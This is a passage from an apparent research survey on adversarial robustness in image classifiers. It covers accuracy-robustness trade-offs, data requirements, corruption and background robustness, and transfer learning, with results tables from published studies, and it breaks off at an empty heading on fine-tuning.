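Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The errors below are calculated from their reported accuracies.

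| Weight 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 removed 22.5 points of boundary error and added 4.3 points of natural error. Raising it from 1 to 5 removed only another 11.2 points and added 5.3, so the same reduction in boundary error adds more natural error at higher weights. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues think the loss was small because MNIST is an easier task. These experiments measure the trade-off for one training method and can't show whether a different method would avoid it.

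### Too few examples for robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ask how many training examples robustness requires. In their main example, each input has d features, and the two classes are clouds of points centred on θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so within each class a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of d, so when d is large, σ is larger than the size of the mean.

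A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier can use that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of features.

An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation by moving every feature in the direction that lowers the classifier's score, which reduces the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are an average over n examples, the noise in each one is σ/√n, so the sum of the absolute weights is roughly dσ/√n as long as noise dominates. The score of a clean input averages about d, so the attack fails only when εσ/√n is below about 1. This requires n to exceed roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

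Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy when ε is at most 1/4, and that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows almost in proportion to √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10-sized input, while one example is enough for clean accuracy at any d.

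The size of this gap depends on the data. In a second example, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels resemble this case, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness.

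The theory fits the behaviour of networks on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially until it fitted the training images under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images. The theory explains low robust accuracy but not the loss of clean accuracy. In their Gaussian example, a classifier trained on enough data has an error rate of at most 1% on both clean and attacked inputs.

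### How correct examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to finite training data. Adversarial training in effect adds altered images with correct labels to the training set. They show that these additions can make a network less accurate, even when a perfect rule exists and the network can represent it.

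The simplest case is a linear rule that predicts a number from three features, with true coefficients 1, 0 and 1. The training set has a single input, (0, 0, 1), which determines only the third coefficient. Many rules fit this example. The training method produces the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, (0, 0, 1), in which only the first coefficient is wrong.

Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, shows that the first two coefficients add up to 1. The sum of squared coefficients is smallest when both are 0.5. The error in the first coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second, which had been right by luck, is now also wrong by 0.5. If the first two features are uncorrelated in the test inputs and have mean squares of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the added example is correct.

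Raghunathan and colleagues derive a general formula for how extra points change clean error. The extra points provide information that reduces error, but they can also introduce new errors in other directions. Clean error can't rise if the original and extra points together cover every direction, or if the test inputs vary equally in all directions. They illustrate the effect by fitting a smooth curve to a few points on a staircase. A straight line follows the overall slope well. Extra points close to the original ones show that each step is flat, but a smooth curve that bends to fit them strays far from the staircase where there are few points.

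If this happens in neural networks, the loss of accuracy should disappear with enough data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrank as they enlarged the training set. By contrast, in earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it once the training set was large.

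The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and co-workers in which the gap first widens with more data and then closes if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so neither experiment shows whether the gap would eventually close with more data.

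Unlabelled images are a cheaper source of additional data. In robust self-training, a standard model learns from the labelled images and then labels a large collection of unlabelled ones. A second network learns from both collections, with a loss that covers clean and attacked versions of each image. On clean images, this loss keeps the second network's predictions close to those of the accurate standard model.

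Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the loss of accuracy in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data. The resulting model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, against a 20-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

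| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The fairest comparison is between methods that use the same images. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and by 4.6 points with them. For TRADES, the loss falls from 11.2 points to 6.7. More data clearly helps, but the networks still lose some accuracy, whereas the loss is zero in the linear theorem. The labels from the standard model seem to matter too. An earlier method that used the unlabelled images only to make the network's outputs consistent under attack had a clean accuracy of just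 83.2%.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy was 95.0%, slightly above the 94.6% from standard training. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

With very little data, adversarial training can make a model less robust. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies attacks that remove information about the class, such as covering part of an object. In its linear example, one feature carries the signal and the others contain only noise. Because there are fewer training examples than features, a classifier can separate the examples partly by their noise.

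Training against an attacker who can move the signal by ε shrinks the usable distance from r to r − 2ε but leaves the noise unchanged, so the classifier relies more on noise. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the weight on the signal relative to the noise falls to a quarter of what standard training gives. Clarysse and colleagues prove that robust error in this setting rises steadily with the ε used in training. They saw the same effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could cover a 2-by-2-pixel patch, but adversarial training helped on larger subsets.

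### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that nothing about real image datasets forces robust models to be less accurate. If classes overlapped or nearly touched, some pairs of images from different classes would lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other, so an attacker could move both images to the same point. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

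| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy training images in the last two datasets. In every case, the closest pair of images from different classes is more than 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some colour value, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

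Yang and colleagues prove that if any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest class. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier picks the same class.

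They conclude that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to images. The theorem assumes that the classes' bell curves overlap and that the perturbation budget is at least as large as the distance between the class averages of each weak feature. In image datasets, the classes are well separated and the budgets used are much smaller.

Distances within a finite dataset are weak evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because high-dimensional points are nearly always far apart. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues define, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. With so many noisy features, any two inputs almost certainly differ a lot in at least one of them. The closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart, while the separation test requires a distance of only 2ε = 0.12. The sample would easily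 pass, even though no classifier for that distribution can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all the images a class could contain, and that extending the conclusion beyond the datasets requires assuming that the datasets are representative.

The existence of such a classifier does not make it learnable either. The one in the proof uses the distance to every possible image of each class, so building it would require knowing the right answers in advance. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, an adversarially trained network did much worse on new images than on its training images. On CIFAR-10, it classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. By comparison, a standard model's clean accuracy fell by 6.2 points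 between training and test images.

They therefore blamed current training methods and tried to improve them with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of robust self-training (here without unlabelled images) from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the 96.7% of a standard model with dropout. It also raised robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of a strongly weighted TRADES network by 3.7 points but its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

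*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the amount of training data. Computation may be another obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is merely accurate.

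### Classifiers that are too simple

Preetum Nakkiran argued in 2019 that an accurate and robust classifier may exist but be too complex for the type of model in use. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise his result for one particular classification problem. Every linear classifier for it satisfies

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

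for some positive number γ. If γ were ½, for example, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. A more complex classifier can avoid the limit. This differs from the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which Morris and colleagues describe as a result about linear classifiers but which in fact covers classifiers of every kind.

Nakkiran's view has some support. In the rounding example of Schmidt and colleagues, a small departure from linearity removes the need for extra data, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks need more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images, so a lack of flexibility can't be the whole explanation.

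A network's ability to fit random labels on clean images doesn't settle whether it is complex enough to be robust, because giving the right answer everywhere within the perturbation budget is harder. Stronger evidence against the simplicity argument comes from the CIFAR-10 networks of Schmidt and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, which withstood nearly all attacks on their training images and failed mainly on new ones. Those networks were complex enough to be robust on the training set, so anyone attributing the failures to simplicity would have to show that robustness on new images requires a still more complex rule.

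### Small budgets and fixed budgets

In October 2026, Morris and colleagues published a theorem about classifiers that can have any shape. The Bayes boundary between two classes gives the lowest possible clean error, and the adversarial boundary gives the lowest possible robust error for a budget ε. The theorem limits how far apart these boundaries can be. The distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. Both limits apply within any bounded region and require the odds of the two classes to change at a definite rate across the Bayes boundary.

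Because the two classifiers disagree only between the boundaries, a small enough budget has only a small effect on the answers. An earlier theorem by Morris and Murray used ε^(1/(d+2)) instead of √ε or ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that expression is 0.999, so the older limit was practically useless. The new exponents don't depend on d, but the constants still do. In the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR-10, dε is about 96, but the ℓ∞ distance between two images is at most 1, so the new theorem gives no useful limit for such images unless the other factors in the constant are very small.

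Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but it requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, d. For a boundary with corners, that number is roughly ε to the power −3d/2, which is already 10¹⁵ for ten features and ε = 0.1. The theorem therefore supports the view that a small budget doesn't in principle force a large loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that anyone could train a robust and accurate classifier on photographs.

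Even when the attack budget is fixed, robustness can still permanently lower accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves this for a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and has to classify another input, which has been attacked, without changing its parameters. In every task, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same shape and separation, but the directions of the features vary randomly between tasks.

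Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep network, adversarially trained on many such tasks, approaches the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on a new task. When the features that carry information about the class have different noise levels, standard training leaves robust error a fixed amount above that minimum, even with unlimited data, and adversarial training leaves a fixed gap in clean accuracy. If all the informative features are equally noisy, neither effect occurs.

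Robustness lowers accuracy because the best feature weights for the two goals differ. For clean accuracy, each feature's weight should be its average divided by its variance, so even a small signal gets a large weight if it has little noise. For robustness, the divisor is the variance plus a number τ that grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose one feature has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, and another has an average of 1 and a variance of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.69, which corresponds to a τ of 1, can reverse the first average but not the second.

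| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean accuracy | 10 and 1 | 99.3% | 35.1% |
| Best for robust accuracy | 0.48 and 0.50 | 92.6% | 69.5% |

Like the many weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the quiet feature is reliable on clean inputs but easy to reverse.

Kumano's results also reproduce the data requirement that Schmidt and colleagues found. Under conditions that keep the attacker's budget just below the distance from zero to a class average, one labelled example in the input is enough to come close to the best clean error. Coming equally close to the best robust error takes a number of labelled examples proportional to √d.

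Kumano then trained standard non-linear transformers with six layers on pairs of image classes and tested them on new classes. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another image collection, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. Because these networks learned from limited data, the drops in clean accuracy could come from fragile features, too few examples, or both.

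## Training experiments: does gaining one kind of robustness bring the other?

Researchers test whether one kind of robustness brings the other by changing how a network learns while keeping its architecture and training images as similar as possible. They measure both kinds of robustness in the trained network. Most of these experiments use adversarial training and measure how it affects accuracy on corrupted or unfamiliar images.

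### Adversarial training and noise training

In 2019, Ford and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks of the same general type. One had standard training, one was an adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released, and the others were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation varied at random between zero and a maximum σ. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities and excluding Gaussian noise, which the noise-trained networks had already seen.

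| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Noise, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Both methods raised the average by almost five points. Adversarial training did better on every kind of blur, and noise training did better on every kind of noise. Noise training also made the network more resistant to small adversarial changes, though less than adversarial training did. Each method therefore also gave some of the robustness that the other is meant to improve.

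The gain from adversarial training is uneven, however. Accuracy fell on seven of the 15 corruptions. It rose by a total of 87 points on glass blur and the three kinds of noise but fell by a total of 17 points on the other 11 corruptions, so average accuracy would have fallen slightly if the benchmark had left out glass blur and noise.

The largest losses came at high severity. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86% to 55% on the most severe contrast reduction and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the densest fog. Accuracy was even lower with noise training, at 19.4% on that contrast reduction and 38.0% in that fog. On the mildest contrast reduction, adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 8 points, about as much as on clean images, so most of the roughly 30-point loss at the highest severity must come from a specific weakness to low contrast.

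Training on stronger noise, with σ up to 0.4, didn't help either, and average accuracy was 74.7%, lower than with standard training. On ImageNet, though, training on noise of that strength raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%, again with losses in fog and low contrast. Ford and colleagues couldn't include adversarial training in the ImageNet comparison because nobody had yet released an ImageNet network that resisted strong attacks.

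Ford and colleagues tested failed ImageNet defences on noisy images. These defences alter a picture before the network classifies it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels or resizing it at random. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, but training on noise raised it from 40% to 68%.

### Fine detail and broad structure

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes, Gilmer and colleagues tested Gilmer's explanation for this mixture of gains and losses, which is that both kinds of training make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad structure. They measured the scale of detail by its frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark (low frequencies) to stripes only a pixel or two wide (high frequencies), and a Fourier transform gives the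 strength of each.

Yin and colleagues characterised each corruption by subtracting the original image from the corrupted one and measuring the frequencies in the difference. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph. Many blurs also mainly change fine detail, by removing it. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the broad structure.

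Yin and colleagues first tested the explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 length of 4. The standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained models made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest ones. When the researchers added random noise of length 8 confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard model's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

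They then produced a similar pattern without adversarial training by placing a filter in front of a network to remove fine detail. On CIFAR-10-C, the filter raised accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 88% and lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 82%. On ImageNet, they used a filter that removed the broadest structure instead. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on reduced contrast, but fell on the other ten corruptions tested. These filter experiments are the best evidence for the frequency explanation because they directly change which frequencies the network receives.

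Training against small perturbations pushes a network towards broad structure because fine detail is faint, and an attacker limited to small changes can erase or reverse a faint pattern but not a strong one. Fine detail is also informative, since networks trained on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies were over 50% accurate, although people can barely see anything in such pictures. Fine detail therefore resembles the weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. A network that trains under attack does better by ignoring it, and ignoring it also makes noise and blur less harmful.

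Adversarial training can count as an overall gain or loss depending on how one combines the scores. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81%, but the mean corruption error, calculated here relative to the standard model instead of AlexNet, rose from 100 to 108. Because this measure averages ratios of errors, it gives heavy weight to losses on corruptions that the standard model handles well. In fog, errors rose from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7, while in shot noise they fell from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.5.

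The experiment with fog-like noise remains an exception. That training made the network more resistant to low-frequency noise, but accuracy in the densest real fog fell from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but can't ignore low ones, because so much of the information in photographs is at low frequencies.

The trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog isn't inevitable either. AutoAugment, a training method that applies a learned mixture of image transformations, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86% and lowered the mean corruption error to 64. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations to keep the test fair. However, some networks trained for corruption robustness have almost no adversarial robustness.

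The frequency measurements also help explain why JPEG compression failed as a defence. Compression removes fine detail, but the standard model makes errors at almost every frequency, so an attacker can use coarser patterns instead. Yin and colleagues measured a similar shift after adversarial training. The changes that fooled the trained network had more of their strength at low frequencies than those that fooled the standard model.

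In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) later applied the same kind of analysis to a natural shift. The new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 differ from the original test images mainly at low frequencies, as images with altered brightness or contrast do, so the frequency explanation gives no reason to expect adversarial training to help with them. They also looked for a property of networks that would predict accuracy under many shifts. Clean accuracy was often a good predictor, but it failed for pixelation and noise, and no other measure they tried was consistently better.

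### The size of the training budget

Several papers before 2021 reported that adversarial training did not improve corruption robustness, or even reduced it. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) noted in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that those papers had tested publicly available networks without adjusting the perturbation budget used in training. Kireev et al. trained their own networks with a range of budgets.

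A ResNet-18 with standard training was about 75% accurate on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Ford and colleagues had found a gain with an adversarially trained network of a different architecture, so whether training at the usual budget raises or lowers accuracy can vary between experiments.

Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at larger budgets to the loss of clean accuracy. A larger budget makes the network less sensitive to changes in the image, but the network also makes more mistakes on clean images, and those mistakes carry over to corrupted ones. Corruption robustness therefore peaks at a much smaller budget than robust accuracy under standard attacks does.

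The next table compares the best small-budget networks with networks trained by other methods. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes, and AugMix trains on blends of several randomly altered copies of each image.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
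| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight or nine points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on ImageNet-100. Kireev and colleagues chose each perturbation budget by its score on the test corruptions. This could exaggerate the gains, but choosing it on separate corruptions led to the same results. AugMix did better on both datasets and lost almost no clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with fog or low contrast, adversarial training, noise training and a related method all reduced accuracy.

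Training the ℓ2 network against changes of length 0.1 helped with corruptions, even though typical corruptions are about ten times longer. Kireev and colleagues compare this with training on noise of a fixed strength. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always has a length close to 2.8, so a network trained only on such noise learns from images at that distance and not from closer ones. Its loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and rose when the noise was weaker. Adversarial training can use changes of any length up to its limit, so it leaves no such gap. Adding noise to only half the training images largely solved the problem and raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 80.5% to 85.0%. This comparison favours noise training somewhat, because the test corruptions include noise.

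Adversarial training can also add to the gains from other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the pixels. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

### Backgrounds and other misleading cues

Most corruptions degrade an object and its background together. Natural shifts often change the background instead. A cow might appear on a beach, for example, and a network that uses grass as evidence of a cow will then make mistakes. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. Features of the cow itself are called core features.

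Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features. Their theory concerns a linear rule that predicts a number Y from features X using weights θ. They show that the loss under attack equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\,|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2\right]$$

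The first term inside the brackets is the rule's ordinary error, and the second is the most that an attacker can add to it. The second term equals the attack budget ε times the size of the weights, and the norm that limits the attack determines how that size is measured. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the length of the weight vector. For an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, it is the largest absolute value of any weight. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

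Suppose a core feature predicts Y perfectly and a spurious feature is almost a copy of it. The rule can put all its weight on the core feature or split the weight equally between the two.

| Attack | Size of weights, core feature only (1 and 0) | Size of weights, both features (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Using the spurious feature makes the rule slightly less accurate but forces an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker to spread the budget over more features. If the budget is large enough, the added robustness outweighs the lost accuracy. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so dividing the weight between features doesn't help. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third on the spurious feature has the same effect on the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and an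 ℓ∞ attacker can do only a third of the damage. The theory therefore predicts that ℓ1 and ℓ2 training increase reliance on spurious features, and that ℓ∞ training does so only when those features have a larger scale.

The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which isn't true of a cue such as colour. It also describes the loss that adversarial training aims to minimise, but doesn't account for training on a limited number of examples.

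Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two norms and five budgets for each norm. In one test, they divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its clean accuracy. The ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, where corruptions affect objects and backgrounds alike. The ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds.

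This test is weak evidence about backgrounds because ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint of objects, and lower clean accuracy alone can reduce the ratio. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to standard models for ImageNetV2 predicts a ratio of 0.84 at the clean accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (75.8%) and 0.75 at that of the version trained with the largest ℓ2 budget (56.1%).

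Tests that change only the background are more convincing. ImageNet-9 contains objects from nine broad classes that its creators cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from a different picture of the same class, and in another it comes from a picture of a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions measures how much a network depends on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger difference than the corresponding standard models. For the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard model.

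Results were similar on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds appear on the matching kind of background. Moayeri and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network on these pictures, to keep the adversarially trained features unchanged. The gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than the standard model's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

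The contrast between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits the theory. However, Moayeri and colleagues also tested wider ℓ∞ networks, and some of these relied on backgrounds less than the standard model did. Their theory explains how ℓ∞ training could leave a spurious feature unused, but not how it could reduce reliance on one.

They also showed that a spurious feature can improve adversarial robustness. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a red or green tint that indicated which half of the classes the picture probably belonged to. They then trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on pictures with the same tints. Networks trained on a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack. The tint changed a colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so an attack within that budget couldn't erase it. This robustness is no use once the tint stops matching the class.

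In January 2026, Wang and colleagues revised the account of when adversarial training increases this reliance. Their theory has two classes and two features. The core feature always indicates the right class, and the spurious feature does so with probability ζ. They vary ζ and the separability of each feature, which is how far apart the two classes lie on that feature relative to its random variation. To keep the mathematics manageable, they replace adversarial training with a two-stage procedure in which they fit a linear classifier, then attack the training data once and fit a new classifier to the attacked data.

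In one study, training with ℓ∞ attacks could improve accuracy on balanced test data, in which the spurious feature predicts the correct label only half the time. This happened when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable, training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks could reduce accuracy.

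The formula for the new classifier suggests why. If each feature has a variance of 1 and the balance between the features otherwise stays the same, an ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same amount from both weights. For example, if the core feature has a weight of 2 and the spurious one a weight of 1, subtracting 0.5 from each leaves 1.5 and 0.5, so the spurious feature's share falls from a third to a quarter. If the spurious feature starts with the larger weight, its share grows instead. The spurious feature has the smaller weight when the correlation is weaker or the core feature is more separable. An ℓ2 attack reduces each weight roughly in proportion to its size, so the shares stay roughly the same.

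Full adversarial training of linear classifiers on synthetic data gave similar results to the two-stage version. Wang and colleagues didn't test photographs, because they had no good way to measure how separable the features in them are. Their result may explain the mixed behaviour of the ℓ∞ networks, but nobody can yet use it to predict whether a particular image classifier will benefit.

### Transfer to new tasks

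An adversarially trained network may classify ImageNet pictures less accurately but still have learned more useful features. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 12 other image classification tasks. Moayeri and colleagues later took the 20 networks they used from the collection this group released.

Salman and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks to new tasks in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on the outputs of its last internal layer. In full-network transfer, they continued training all the parameters on the new task. For each task, they compared the best standard model with the best adversarially trained one.

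| New task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, adversarial | Full network, standard | Full network, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

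With fixed features, the adversarially trained networks had higher average accuracy across the 12 tasks, but more than half of the total gain came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With full-network transfer, the average gain was less than one percentage point. The advantage did not depend on better ImageNet accuracy. One architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet after standard training and 56.8% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3, but after transfer to CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained version scored 97.3% and the standard version 96.1%.

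The best training budget depended on the task, as it did for corruptions. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspected that tasks with fine distinctions need smaller budgets. To test this, they shrank the pictures from every task to CIFAR-10's size and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. The budget then affected all the tasks in nearly the same way as the CIFAR ones. This fits the frequency explanation, since a network that ignores fine detail loses little when the pictures contain none.

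A network can transfer better without being more robust to distribution shift, because it learns from labelled examples of the new task. Backgrounds that go with certain classes in the new training pictures usually do so in the test pictures too, so a network can rely heavily on backgrounds and still transfer well. Salman and colleagues tested robustness to shift more directly on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have the textures of paintings. The adversarially trained networks beat the standard ones there even without further training, which is a gain under one kind of artificial shift.

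### Changes during fine-tuning

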